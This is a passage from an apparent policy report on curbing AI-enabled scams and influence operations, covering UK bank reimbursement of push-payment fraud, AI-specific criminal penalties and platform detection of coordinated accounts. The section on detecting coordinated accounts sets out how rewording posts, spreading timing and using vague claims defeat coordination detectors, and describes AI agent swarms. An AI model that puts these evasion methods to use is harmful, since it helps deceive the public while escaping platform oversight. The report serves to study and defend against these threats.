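| Technology | Hold every first payment over $1,000 for 24 hours | Firms are similar and methods change slowly | It can become outdated |
| Management | Identify weak points, write a plan, follow it and keep records | Firms differ and results are hard to measure | The plan can become a paper exercise |
| Performance (outcome) | Keep scam losses below a set share of payments | The regulator can measure results cheaply | It fails when results are rare, late or disputed |

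"Technology" here includes required steps as well as devices, so the 24-hour hold belongs in that row even though it needs no new equipment. The hold passes the swap test, but a technology rule that requires banks to run a deepfake detector on every call would fail it. That rule would also become less effective as new generators appear.

US meat and poultry plants follow a management-based rule that the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Each plant has to identify what could contaminate its food, choose the points where it can control each hazard, and set a limit for each point. It then has to check that it meets those limits, record the results, and correct any failures. A bank could do the same for the points where a customer adds a payment recipient or changes a phone number.

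Regulators who use this approach have to decide how much detail to require. If they ask only for "appropriate" procedures, inspectors can't easily tell whether a firm has complied. But a long list of required procedures removes the flexibility that makes the approach attractive. They also have to decide whether firms must follow their plans. Massachusetts, for example, required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans.

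Performance-based rules give firms the most freedom and usually cost less than technology-based ones, provided regulators can measure the results. Payment fraud suits them fairly well because the loss is a sum of money and victims often notice it within days. But some accidents are too rare for regulators to judge firms by their results. A chemical plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and a plant with a 1 in 100 chance each year still has a 90% chance. A regulator could therefore learn little from a decade of results about which plant was ten times as dangerous. The damage from a disaster may also exceed everything the company owns, so liability can't fully deter the risk.

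Other results come too late. Coglianese and Lazer note that meat sometimes must leave the plant before laboratory results are ready. Similarly, criminals may use stolen personal data years after a breach. Results can also be disputed, as when a deceptive political campaign reaches a million voters and nobody can show whose vote it changed. In these cases, regulators must rely more on rules about methods or management. They can also combine approaches, as the Department of Agriculture does by adding tests for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* to its planning requirements.

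### Higher penalties for using AI

All these rules can apply equally to humans and AI, but some lawmakers want the penalty to depend on AI use. The U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) would set separate penalties for mail, wire and bank fraud, money laundering and impersonation of federal officials when someone commits them "with the assistance of artificial intelligence." Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the bill in the House on 25 November 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. congress.wiki's page on the bill lists no progress since that day.

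The bill described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025) would mainly raise fines. Although the announcement describes the bill as raising maximum prison terms too, the bill's maximums for AI-assisted crimes, 20 years for mail and wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud, already apply to those crimes without AI. For most mail and wire fraud by individuals, the usual maximum fine would rise from $250,000 to $1 million if AI was involved. The increase would matter only for smaller frauds, because courts can already impose fines of up to twice the loss, which is more than $1 million once the loss exceeds $500,000.

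To obtain the higher fine, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant committed the ordinary fraud, that they used a system meeting the legal definition of AI, and that the system assisted the crime. Because AI use would raise the maximum fine, a jury would generally have to find it beyond a reasonable doubt under the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Southern Union v. United States*. The bill doesn't define how much assistance is enough. A scammer who used AI only to translate a message might face the higher fine, even if a human translator would have worked just as well.

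It could be difficult to prove that AI was used against the mother who lost $15,000 to a fake call from her daughter. If nobody recorded the call, investigators would need other evidence of a cloned voice, such as files on the scammer's computer or a provider's records, and they might find neither. A rule that makes the bank repay her would require proof of the deception and the payment, but not of how the scammer produced the voice.

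The need for this extra proof also weakens the deterrent:

added deterrence = chance of conviction × chance of proving AI use × extra fine paid

Suppose the chance of conviction is 2%, the chance of then proving AI use is 50%, and the offender can pay an extra $50,000. The bill's fine for using AI would add $500 to the expected penalty. If the existing penalty is worth $200,000, raising the chance of conviction from 2% to 3% would add $2,000, whether or not the offender used AI. On these illustrative numbers, hiring more fraud investigators would deter more fraud than an AI-specific fine.

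Courts can take the added harm from AI-driven fraud into account directly, which weakens the argument supporters can make that penalties should rise because AI makes fraud more profitable. In MeriTalk's *House Bill Would Boost Penalties for AI-Driven Fraud*, which covers an earlier version of the bill, Lieu calls for harsh punishment of people who use AI to clone voices, make fake videos and doctor documents. US sentencing guidelines already recommend longer sentences for frauds with larger losses or more victims, whether the scammer used AI to reach 10,000 people or hired a call center to do it.

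Italy has already enacted AI-specific penalties in Law 132, which took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025). The official text, in Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), makes AI use a general aggravating circumstance if the prosecutor shows that the AI was an insidious means of committing the crime, hindered the victim's or the authorities' defenses, or made the consequences worse. Under Italian law, such a circumstance can increase a sentence by up to a third. This ties the punishment more closely to harm than the US bill does, but a criminal who hindered the police just as much without AI would not face the same increase.

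For a few crimes, including market manipulation, the Italian law sets a specific sentencing range whenever the offender used AI, and prosecutors don't have to show that the AI had any further effect. The law also created a new offense, with a sentence of one to five years, for harming someone by sharing deceptive AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voices of them without their consent. Prosecutors would have to use some other law to charge a forger who caused the same harm with an equally convincing picture made by hand.

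## What happened to fraud when banks had to repay victims?

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to repay most victims of authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which victims send the money themselves. The criminal might sell goods that don't exist, recommend a fake investment, or pose as a bank, a lover or a relative. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, puts British consumers' losses to APP fraud at £460 million in 2023.

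The criminal keeps the money even if the bank repays the victim, so the rule reduces fraud only if the cost leads banks to stop more scams.

### Who repays, and when

British banks already had to refund payments that a customer never authorized, such as purchases with a stolen card. APP victims depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it repaid 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms repaid 17%. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) replaced the code with a duty that works like this:

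1. The victim reports the scam to the firm that sent the money.
2. Within two hours, the sending firm alerts the firm that received it.
3. The sending firm decides whether the claim qualifies. It has five business days, or up to 35 if it needs more information.
4. It repays the victim up to £85,000 and may deduct up to £100.
5. The receiving firm covers half the cost.

If the mother who paid $15,000 after a call that faked her daughter's voice had instead sent £15,000 from one British bank to another, she would have got back at least £14,900, whether or not AI produced the voice. Each bank would have paid £7,450 of that.

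The equal split gave receiving firms a new reason to prevent fraud, since they had generally paid nothing under the code. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* reports that, before the rule, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups had fraud rates on money received 41 times higher than those groups did.

A firm can refuse to pay if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning that a payment was probably a scam. It can't use this exception against someone whose vulnerability made the scam hard to resist. The rule covers individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than 10 staff, so it wouldn't protect a company the size of Arup. It also excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and disputes with a genuine seller over poor goods. If the mother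 had sent her £15,000 to a foreign account, neither bank would have owed her anything under the rule.

### What the firms changed

Frontier Economics collected evidence from 23 banks and payment firms about what they had done since April 2023. Most had added or improved several controls:

| Control | How it works | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Name check on the recipient | The sending bank asks the receiving bank whether the name the customer typed matches the account | A scammer who gives the account holder's real name |
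| Payment hold | The bank delays a suspicious payment while it investigates | A victim whom the scammer has coached to lie |
| Warning | The app asks what the payment is for and describes similar scams | A victim who trusts the scammer more than the bank |
| Monitoring of receiving accounts | The bank looks for accounts that take in strangers' money and quickly pass it on | Money that leaves before the bank reacts |

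Britain's name check, called Confirmation of Payee, is older than the repayment rule. The largest banks have used it since about 2020, and it now covers around 99% of transfers over Faster Payments, the country's near-instant payment system. It works best when a criminal swaps the account number on a real invoice, because the supplier's name then doesn't match the name on the account.

A change in the law on 30 October 2024 made it easier for banks to hold payments, by letting them delay one for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Some banks use the time to have specialist staff phone the customer and try to convince them that they are being scammed, which the banks call "breaking the spell." These calls can take hours, and some customers still refuse to believe it.

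Monitoring focuses on money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. Speed matters here too, since in the first year of the rule, sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims from the receiving side.

All four controls pass the swap test, even where the bank runs them with AI. One bank described 33 AI-driven models that profile payments and customers, and none needs information about how the scammer wrote the messages. But the controls depend on a payment looking unusual. One firm called prevention "almost non-existent" for small, one-off purchases, since investigating every such payment would overwhelm its staff.

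The firms' own statements suggest that the prospect of repaying victims drove some of this work. One firm that had never signed the voluntary code expected its losses to rise to £15–20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, it added payment holds, clearer warnings and closer monitoring of incoming money, and it says its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already repaid most victims mainly improved existing systems, although several said that the equal split had strengthened the case for spending on mule detection.

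### How much fraud fell

To measure the effect, Frontier Economics used data from 19 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It counted each loss in the month when the scam happened, and only if the victim reported it within six months, so that recent months would be comparable with earlier ones. It then fitted a regression of this form:

monthly losses = 2023 baseline + transition effect + effect after October 2024 + summer effects + error

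The transition runs from January to September 2024, when firms knew the final rule and could prepare for it. The summer effects allow for a yearly peak in losses. The estimated effect after October 2024 is a fall in losses of £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year, about 21% below the 2023 level. The estimated monthly fall is £7.0 million if the transition starts three months earlier and £5.5 million if it starts three months later.

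| Measure | April–December 2023 | October 2024–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam transactions per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Average scam transaction | £779 | £749 |

Victims also got more of their money back. Firms repaid 65% of confirmed losses after the rule, up from 54% before it. The PSR (2026) gives a rate of 88%, or £316 million over the first 18 months, because it excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. For example, an unreimbursed scam payment to a crypto exchange could lower the 65% figure but not the 88% figure.

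The firms' total repayments stayed about the same because they repaid a larger share of a smaller total loss. Their other costs rose by £44–56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention. Frontier Economics subtracts that from the £73 million reduction in fraud to estimate a net benefit of £17–29 million. The calculation leaves out the time and trouble that delays cause customers, which the PSR's earlier analysis put at £6–25 million. Including that figure would put the result between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million.

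The evaluation also covered a milder policy. Since October 2023, the PSR has published how much APP fraud passes through the largest banking groups and how much of it they repay. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but few said publication had led them to do anything specific. Customers did not leave the worst performers at a noticeably higher rate. Bad publicity may have put some pressure on smaller firms, but it didn't make them pay for each scam.

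### Did the rule cause the fall?

Every firm came under the rule on the same day, so there was no control group. The regression compares one period with another, so it can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes around the same time, such as the new law on payment holds. Frontier Economics therefore looked at whether fraud fell most at the firms whose costs the rule had increased most.

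Firms with the highest fraud rates improved more than those with the lowest. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not improve. For outgoing fraud, the five worst firms cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

An effective rule would produce this pattern, but chance would produce some of it too. Firms that happened to have an unusually bad or good 2023 would probably have moved back toward their usual results anyway. Firms with weak controls may also have been catching up with the rest of the industry. The interviews make the rule a more convincing explanation, especially for incoming fraud, but they don't show how much of the 21% it caused.

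Losses had also begun to fall before the rule applied. They were 18% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports a 20% drop in cases across 2024, which the trade body UK Finance attributed to better detection and greater public awareness. Some of the early fall could be due to firms preparing for the rule, because they had known its final terms since December 2023. UK Finance represents banks, so it may also have been reluctant to credit a rule that makes them repay victims.

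A harder problem is that UK Finance counted £576 million in APP losses in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. It records a scam when a firm closes the claim, whereas the evaluation uses the date of the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, judging by 594 cases from one claims company, so many of the investment losses that UK Finance counted in 2025 probably came from scams that began before the rule.

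Late reports of investment scams don't explain the whole gap, though. When Frontier Economics left them out of UK Finance's figures, claims were still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier. Frontier's own data showed a similar rise, of 20%, when arranged by claim date. The two datasets therefore agree, but this doesn't explain why arranging the data by a different date turns the rise into a fall. Romance scams, which victims also report late, may explain part of the gap. Fraud may also have grown again during 2025, after an initial drop.

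Newer figures make that second possibility more plausible. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports APP losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. If an investment scam reported in that period took 18 months to come to light, it would date from the second half of 2024, around when the rule began. Most other scams come to light much sooner, so old cases can explain less of the increase than they could in 2025. Some of the increase may come from payments that UK Finance counts but the rule doesn't cover. But the PSR reports that repayments under the rule also reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, even though firms closed 6% fewer reimbursable claims than in the third quarter of 2025.

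The PSR announced that "APP reimbursement is working" and credited the policy with preventing nearly 35,000 scams a year. The evaluators were more cautious, concluding that the rule was at least partly responsible, and they covered only its first year. They also point out that fraud might have grown without the rule, partly because of AI. In that case the true benefit would be larger than £73 million, though nobody knows how much fraud would have grown.

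### Where the fraud went

Displacement is the movement of harmful activity to places or methods that a safeguard doesn't cover. The clearest possible example here is fraud through payments abroad. Consumers' losses to international APP scams were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Criminals who can no longer rely on British mule accounts have an obvious reason to use foreign ones, and most people interviewed for the evaluation believed criminals were doing this.

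If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, it would cancel more than half of the measured fall in fraud. Frontier Economics combined this assumption with a more favorable one, that late-reported scams fell as much as the others and saved another £18 million:

£73m + £18m − £39m − (£44m to £56m) = −£4m to £8m

On these assumptions, the rule roughly breaks even. It would still shift losses from victims to banks and spare some people the distress of being scammed, neither of which appears in this calculation.

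Crypto scams grew even more, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but they are weaker evidence of displacement. They were already growing before the PSR settled the rule, and losses fell slightly after it took effect. Many firms also included them in the data behind the 21% fall, so subtracting them all would count some of them twice. The rule also leaves out transfers between two accounts at the same firm. Scam cases involving these transfers rose from under 2,000 to nearly 18,000, mostly for small sums. Losses from unauthorized fraud, such as stolen card details, barely changed.

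Criminals also changed their tactics for payments the rule covered. Some firms reported that after they tightened controls on large payments, scammers began telling victims to send several smaller ones. The average claim involved 1.7 payments over the whole period but 2.0 in July 2025. Scam transactions reached 44,600 in June 2025, above their 2023 peak, though a shift toward low-value purchase scams explains much of the increase.

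Scammers can get around any threshold that applies to each payment separately by splitting the money into smaller payments. If a bank reviews payments over £1,000, a scammer can collect £3,000 in four payments of £750. The bank can catch this by applying the threshold to the total a customer sends to a new recipient over several days, which is a rate limit measured in pounds. A scammer could then spread the money across several recipients, but would need more mule accounts.

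### Careless customers, false claims and delays

There is little sign so far that customers have become less careful, as banks had warned they would once someone else paid for their mistakes. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, according to the PSR, and 2% in early 2026. Repeat claims have risen, but no faster than before the rule. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the policy existed, so most could not have been taking more risks because of it.

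That could change as more people learn about it. In the same survey, 53% of people who had once been reimbursed were confident they would get their money back again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims. The low rejection rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because firms say gross negligence is hard to prove. They also apply the test very differently. One firm rejected over a quarter of its claims for gross negligence, while others never rejected a claim on that ground.

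False claims are harder to count, since a successful one looks like a real scam. Firms established that the customer was lying, and rejected the claim, in only 0.5% of claims by value. At the 18 firms that reported suspected false claims, the number rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but Frontier Economics traced the whole increase to one group of medium-sized and large firms that had not signed the old code. Disputes over disappointing purchases are a bigger burden. For every £100 of confirmed scam losses, firms rejected another £16 in claims that they judged to be ordinary disputes with a seller.

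The evidence on delays is the weakest. Firms said they had frozen more payments and asked more questions, especially about crypto, foreign transfers and customers who seemed vulnerable. A frozen payment can stop a business from paying its staff on time, and a frozen account can leave someone without money for food. But the firms supplied no comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they had stopped, so nobody can say how much over-blocking the rule has caused. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, which suggests the delays haven't driven many people away.

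### What other countries require

Other governments have chosen narrower duties to repay, or have spread the duties across more kinds of company. The mother's £15,000, or its local equivalent, shows how much the details matter:

| Place | When a victim gets money back | Would the mother qualify? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | After most domestic APP scams | Yes, unless she was grossly negligent | In force since October 2024 |
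| Singapore | When a bank or phone company breached a listed duty and a phishing scam led to an unauthorized payment | No, because she made the payment herself | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | When a bank, phone company or online platform breached its duties | Only if one of them did | Law passed in February 2025; duties begin only after the government designates each sector |
| EU | When the scammer posed as the customer's bank, among other cases | Not on that ground | Political agreement in November 2025; refund duty not yet in application |

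Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework assigns losses according to whether companies met a list of duties. For example, a bank must block risky actions for 12 hours after someone sets up a new digital security token, and must act if more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves the account within a day. If the bank failed in a duty, it bears the loss. If only the phone company failed, the phone company pays. If both met all their duties, the customer bears the loss but can still take a complaint to a dispute service. Companies therefore know what they have to do, but have less reason to do anything that isn't on the list.

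Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with large fines for those that don't. It covers social media and search advertising as well as banks, but victims must show that a company failed to meet its obligations before they can get compensation. *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, argues that many victims still pay for the failures of banks and regulators.

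The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would make banks refund customers deceived by scammers posing as their bank. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate the banks. Euro-area banks have had to check recipients' names since October 2025. In Ireland, APP scams rose from 35% of payment fraud by value in 2024 to over 45% in the central bank's latest review, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*.

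British banks want the UK to follow Australia and Europe in involving platforms. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), they complain that they are the only sector that must reimburse victims, although 66% of APP fraud begins online and another 17% through phone networks. They have an interest in sharing the bill, but their argument also fits the principle of charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A marketplace can remove a fake seller once, while dozens of banks would each have to spot the payments. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) planned a consultation for December 2026 that would consider collecting annual data on the platforms scammers use, but it doesn't propose making those platforms pay.

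The four approaches have different rules about who was impersonated, who made the payment and which company failed, but none of them makes a refund depend on whether AI produced the voice or the message.

### Would deepfake checks do better?

If a bank bought software to detect cloned voices and fake video, the software would have nothing to examine in most APP fraud. The victim hears the cloned voice, while the bank sees only its real customer making a payment from her own phone. Many scams involve no voice at all. Purchase scams alone made up 55% of cases in April 2023.

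A detector on the customer's phone could analyze the call, but it would still prevent only a limited share of losses. Scams that start with calls and texts account for 31% of APP losses, according to figures that Frontier Economics cites. If a third of those losses involved a cloned voice, the detector caught 90% of the clones, and every victim heeded the alert, it would prevent about 9% of all APP losses. Both the one-third share and the 90% detection rate are guesses, and the detection rate is generous, since no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy in the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tests.

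One British bank's app protects customers from fake calls without analyzing the voice, by showing whether the bank is really on the phone to them at that moment. If someone claims to be calling from the bank and the app shows no call, the customer can hang up, however convincing the caller sounds. The bank told Frontier Economics that reports of bank impersonation scams had fallen by more than 70% since it introduced this feature along with new detection rules in 2024. This self-reported figure doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, and the criminals may have moved on to other banks' customers. The feature also can't help when the caller impersonates someone other than the bank, such as the customer's daughter.

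Industry-wide losses to impersonation scams and fake-executive fraud fell to record lows in 2025, according to UK Finance. A cloned voice should be most useful in these scams, and cloning had become cheap by then. The figures show that losses can fall without a reliable way to recognize a clone. They can't prove that ordinary controls stopped AI-enabled scams, because they don't show how many of the scams used AI.

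Banks do have to examine voices and faces when customers use them to prove who they are. Suppose a bank's phone line takes a million calls, of which 100 come from criminals using a clone of a customer's voice. A detector that catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of real customers would flag 90 criminals and about 50,000 real customers. The bank could use a flag to ask for another form of proof, but not to lock accounts. If it asked every caller to confirm the request in its app, it would get the same protection without the detector, but each call would take a few seconds longer and customers who don't use the app would have some trouble.

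The case for a deepfake check is strongest when someone opens an account by video or selfie. Hardly any honest applicant has a reason to submit a synthetic face, so a detection would be strong evidence of fraud. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection tools, write in the UK Finance report that criminals already use deepfakes to open accounts and feed fake images directly into the identity check. But a bank would have to choose its detector carefully, because some commercial detectors missed most of the fakes in the VendorBench-100 test.

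Even if the check were perfect, criminals could still pay a real person to open the account with their own face. The receiving bank would owe half of any repayment whether the face was real or fake, so it has reason to keep watching the account after the applicant passes.

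## Can influence operations be stopped by judging behavior instead of origin?

The harm from an influence operation can't be counted the way a bank can count and repay a scam victim's losses. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. This definition requires deception but not AI, so it covers both an office of paid commenters and a program that runs a thousand accounts.

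The content of an influence operation is often lawful and may be true. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. An American who sincerely holds the same views about AI can lawfully post the same words.

The harm is also spread thinly over many people. Around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter under false American identities. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure than a vote. A decade later, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treats it as an open question whether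 such campaigns change public opinion. Defenders therefore have to rely on rules about conduct.

### How platforms find coordinated accounts

In 2019 the researcher Camille François divided influence operations into actors, behavior and content. Suppose a foreign agency runs 50 accounts that pose as nurses and post accurate figures about hospital waiting times. A fact-checker will find nothing wrong with the content. A ban on the agency helps only after investigators have identified it. But a platform can act on the behavior as soon as it establishes that one operator runs all 50 accounts, whether that operator uses AI or types every post by hand.

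Facebook popularized the term coordinated inauthentic behavior in 2018 for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. To find these accounts, platforms look for shared devices, network addresses or payment cards. They compare posting times and account histories, since 50 unrelated people are unlikely to have opened their accounts on the same afternoon. They also build co-sharing networks, which connect accounts that repeatedly post the same links or messages.

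Outside researchers can see only the public posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, score each pair of channels on the messaging service Telegram like this:

tie = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by A × posts by B)

If two channels publish 100 posts each and 20 pairs of posts match, their tie is 0.2. Two news channels with 2,000 posts each might have 60 matching pairs because they cover the same events, but their tie is 0.03. Without the division, the news channels would look three times as suspicious as the smaller pair. The formula also passes the swap test.

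### Which traces AI removes

Platforms rarely know for certain which accounts belong to a campaign, so it is hard to measure how many a detector misses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis addressed this by adding fake campaigns to real data. They collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran, then inserted 5 to 20 invented channels at a time. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel as cover, plus up to four posts pushing a fictional story. The results below use AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

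| Signal | Campaign it catches | Score | What the operator can change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel copies one post | 1.00 | Reword each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared link | Every post carries the same link | 1.00 | Drop the link | About chance |
| Timing | Channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded posts that name an invented group | 0.86–0.93 | Use vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
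| Similar meaning, in any language | Four campaign posts per channel per day | 1.00 | Post vague claims once a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Rewording used to take a writer's time, but a language model can do it with almost no effort. Comparing posts by meaning still exposes a busy campaign, even one that mixes English and Russian, but the scores for the quiet campaigns overstate how well it works. An analyst who investigated the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, because some honest channels resemble each other more closely than the campaign channels do.

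An operator who stays quiet publishes less. Ten channels that each post once a day publish 10 campaign messages instead of 40, and the operator would need 30 more channels to make up the difference. The detector therefore works somewhat like a rate limit, and its value depends on how much extra accounts cost.

The test may understate what a platform can do, since the researchers had no access to login or payment data. But it may also overstate this, because real operators can use old accounts with convincing histories instead of two-week-old channels.

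In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which AI agents imitated 100 of the real channels, and all the detectors failed. The agents' ordinary posts were about 40 times as similar to one another in meaning as the real channels' posts, so a campaign no longer stood out. The campaign channels also published more cover posts in the simulation, which explains part of the failure. If honest people increasingly use the same few models to write their posts, real platforms could have the same problem.

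Some researchers expect operators to hand over the whole campaign to AI. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories and coordinate toward shared goals while varying their content. Under this definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from human-led campaigns that use generative AI. The difference matters for detection because a botnet that follows a fixed script can't respond when a platform starts removing its accounts.

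But a swarm still has to coordinate, and that can leave traces. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones. When the campaign agents knew who their teammates were, they formed denser networks, used more similar messages and re-shared the same posts. Knowing their teammates produced almost as much coordination as holding regular meetings to vote on strategy. But the agents' task was to promote a candidate and a hashtag. Agents told to avoid detection might have interacted less with each other.

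### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

AI doesn't automatically give a campaign an audience. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that operators without credible distribution "are going to struggle" (Michigan Public, 2024). The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) reached audiences partly through real people and established publications.

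In the Russian case, operators used a false identity, "Mia Clark," to set up a Social Research Center and hire researchers in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many with original research. The operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit, to forge leaked documents, and to write reports for their superiors.

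The operators also posed as education officials in Lima and told schools by email to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators' own reports, some schools complied and sent photographs. Articles accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in the press, and one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

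OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on its six-point scale of how far a campaign reaches into public discussion, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted. The operators' reports are weaker evidence of success, because OpenAI found that some of them exaggerated results or took credit for other people's work.

The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of their articles. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Getting editors to accept articles was therefore a better way to reach readers than posting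 fake comments.

An AI-text detector would have been a poor defense against either campaign. Even a perfect detector would have cleared the Latin American researchers' own work, which made the center look respectable. It might have flagged the Iranian articles, but it would also have flagged articles by an honest journalist who used ChatGPT to polish their writing in a second language.

Ordinary checks fit these cases better. A school that received the email could have called the education authority on a number it already had, the same precaution that would have helped Arup. An editor could ask a new contributor for references and contact them independently. But these checks take time that a small publication may not have.

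Payment records can also expose an operation. Lautman describes how researchers found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a coordinator for Politology, a Russian influence network. OpenAI found signs that the fake research center might be connected to the same network, but could not confirm it. Salaries, advertising and subscriptions all leave such records, and AI removes only some of those expenses.

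OpenAI did benefit from knowing that AI was involved, because it could examine the operators' requests to ChatGPT and see the internal reports as well as the finished propaganda. But the operators had already used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia, and they could have run an open model instead.

### Limits on spread

A platform can also slow all messages of a certain kind without deciding which ones are propaganda. The best-known example is WhatsApp's forwarding limit. In 2018 the company capped forwarding at 20 chats at a time, or five in India, and in January 2019 it extended the limit of five to the rest of the world. In April 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards.

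The effect depends on how many new chats each chat passes the message to:

new chats per chat = members × share who forward × chats per forwarder

Suppose every chat has 50 members and one of them (2%) forwards a message once. If people can forward a message to at most 20 chats at a time, it reaches 8,000 new chats in the third round of forwarding. With a limit of five, it reaches 125 in the third round but more than 15,000 in the sixth. Only a limit of one stops the growth, and even that fails if two people in each chat forward the message or one person forwards it repeatedly.

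Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They combined data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia with a model of how diseases spread. The five-forward limit delayed messages considerably but could not stop highly viral ones. After the stricter rule of 2020, WhatsApp reported a 70% fall in the number of highly forwarded messages, but that figure doesn't show how many people copied and pasted messages instead.

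Reducing the number of misleading messages people see doesn't necessarily reduce their false beliefs. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Tiago Ventura and colleagues had some Brazilian users stop viewing images, video and audio on WhatsApp in the three weeks before the 2022 election. These users recalled seeing much less misinformation, but they did not become measurably better at telling false rumors from true stories. A forwarding limit is a much weaker restriction, so on its own it probably does even less to correct beliefs.

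AI can also get around forwarding limits by rewriting a message, since the new version has no forwarding history. In one set of simulated Telegram runs, the ordinary AI agents forwarded campaign posts at most five times but restated the story in their own words 24 to 50 times. Human users may be less likely to rewrite what they read, but a campaign can write the new versions itself.

Advertising is another point of control, because the platform knows who pays. Facebook began requiring US political advertisers to prove their identity and location in 2018, but it is hard to identify which ads are political. Victor Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, examined 33.8 million ads and found that Facebook's enforcement missed 61% more undeclared political ads than it caught. In the US, 55% of the ads it flagged were not political. An operator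 can also hire a local person to pass the identity check, much as the Russians hired local researchers.

Some platforms show where an account is located. X began displaying each account's country in November 2025, and users quickly found popular accounts about American politics that appeared to operate from abroad. A location label gives readers context even when a person writes every post, but an account's operator can falsify it with a VPN, and a foreign account isn't necessarily deceptive.

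The best evidence on location labels comes from China, where the social network Weibo suddenly began displaying users' locations in April 2022. Leo Yang and Yiqing Xu (2025) studied the change in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions on Chinese Social Media*. Overseas users commented as much as before, but users inside China became less willing to comment on local issues in other provinces, partly because the labels prompted more replies attacking people for where they lived. China's political setting is unusual, but the study shows how a rule aimed at outsiders can instead discourage ordinary users from commenting.

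### Grassroots movements and anonymous speakers

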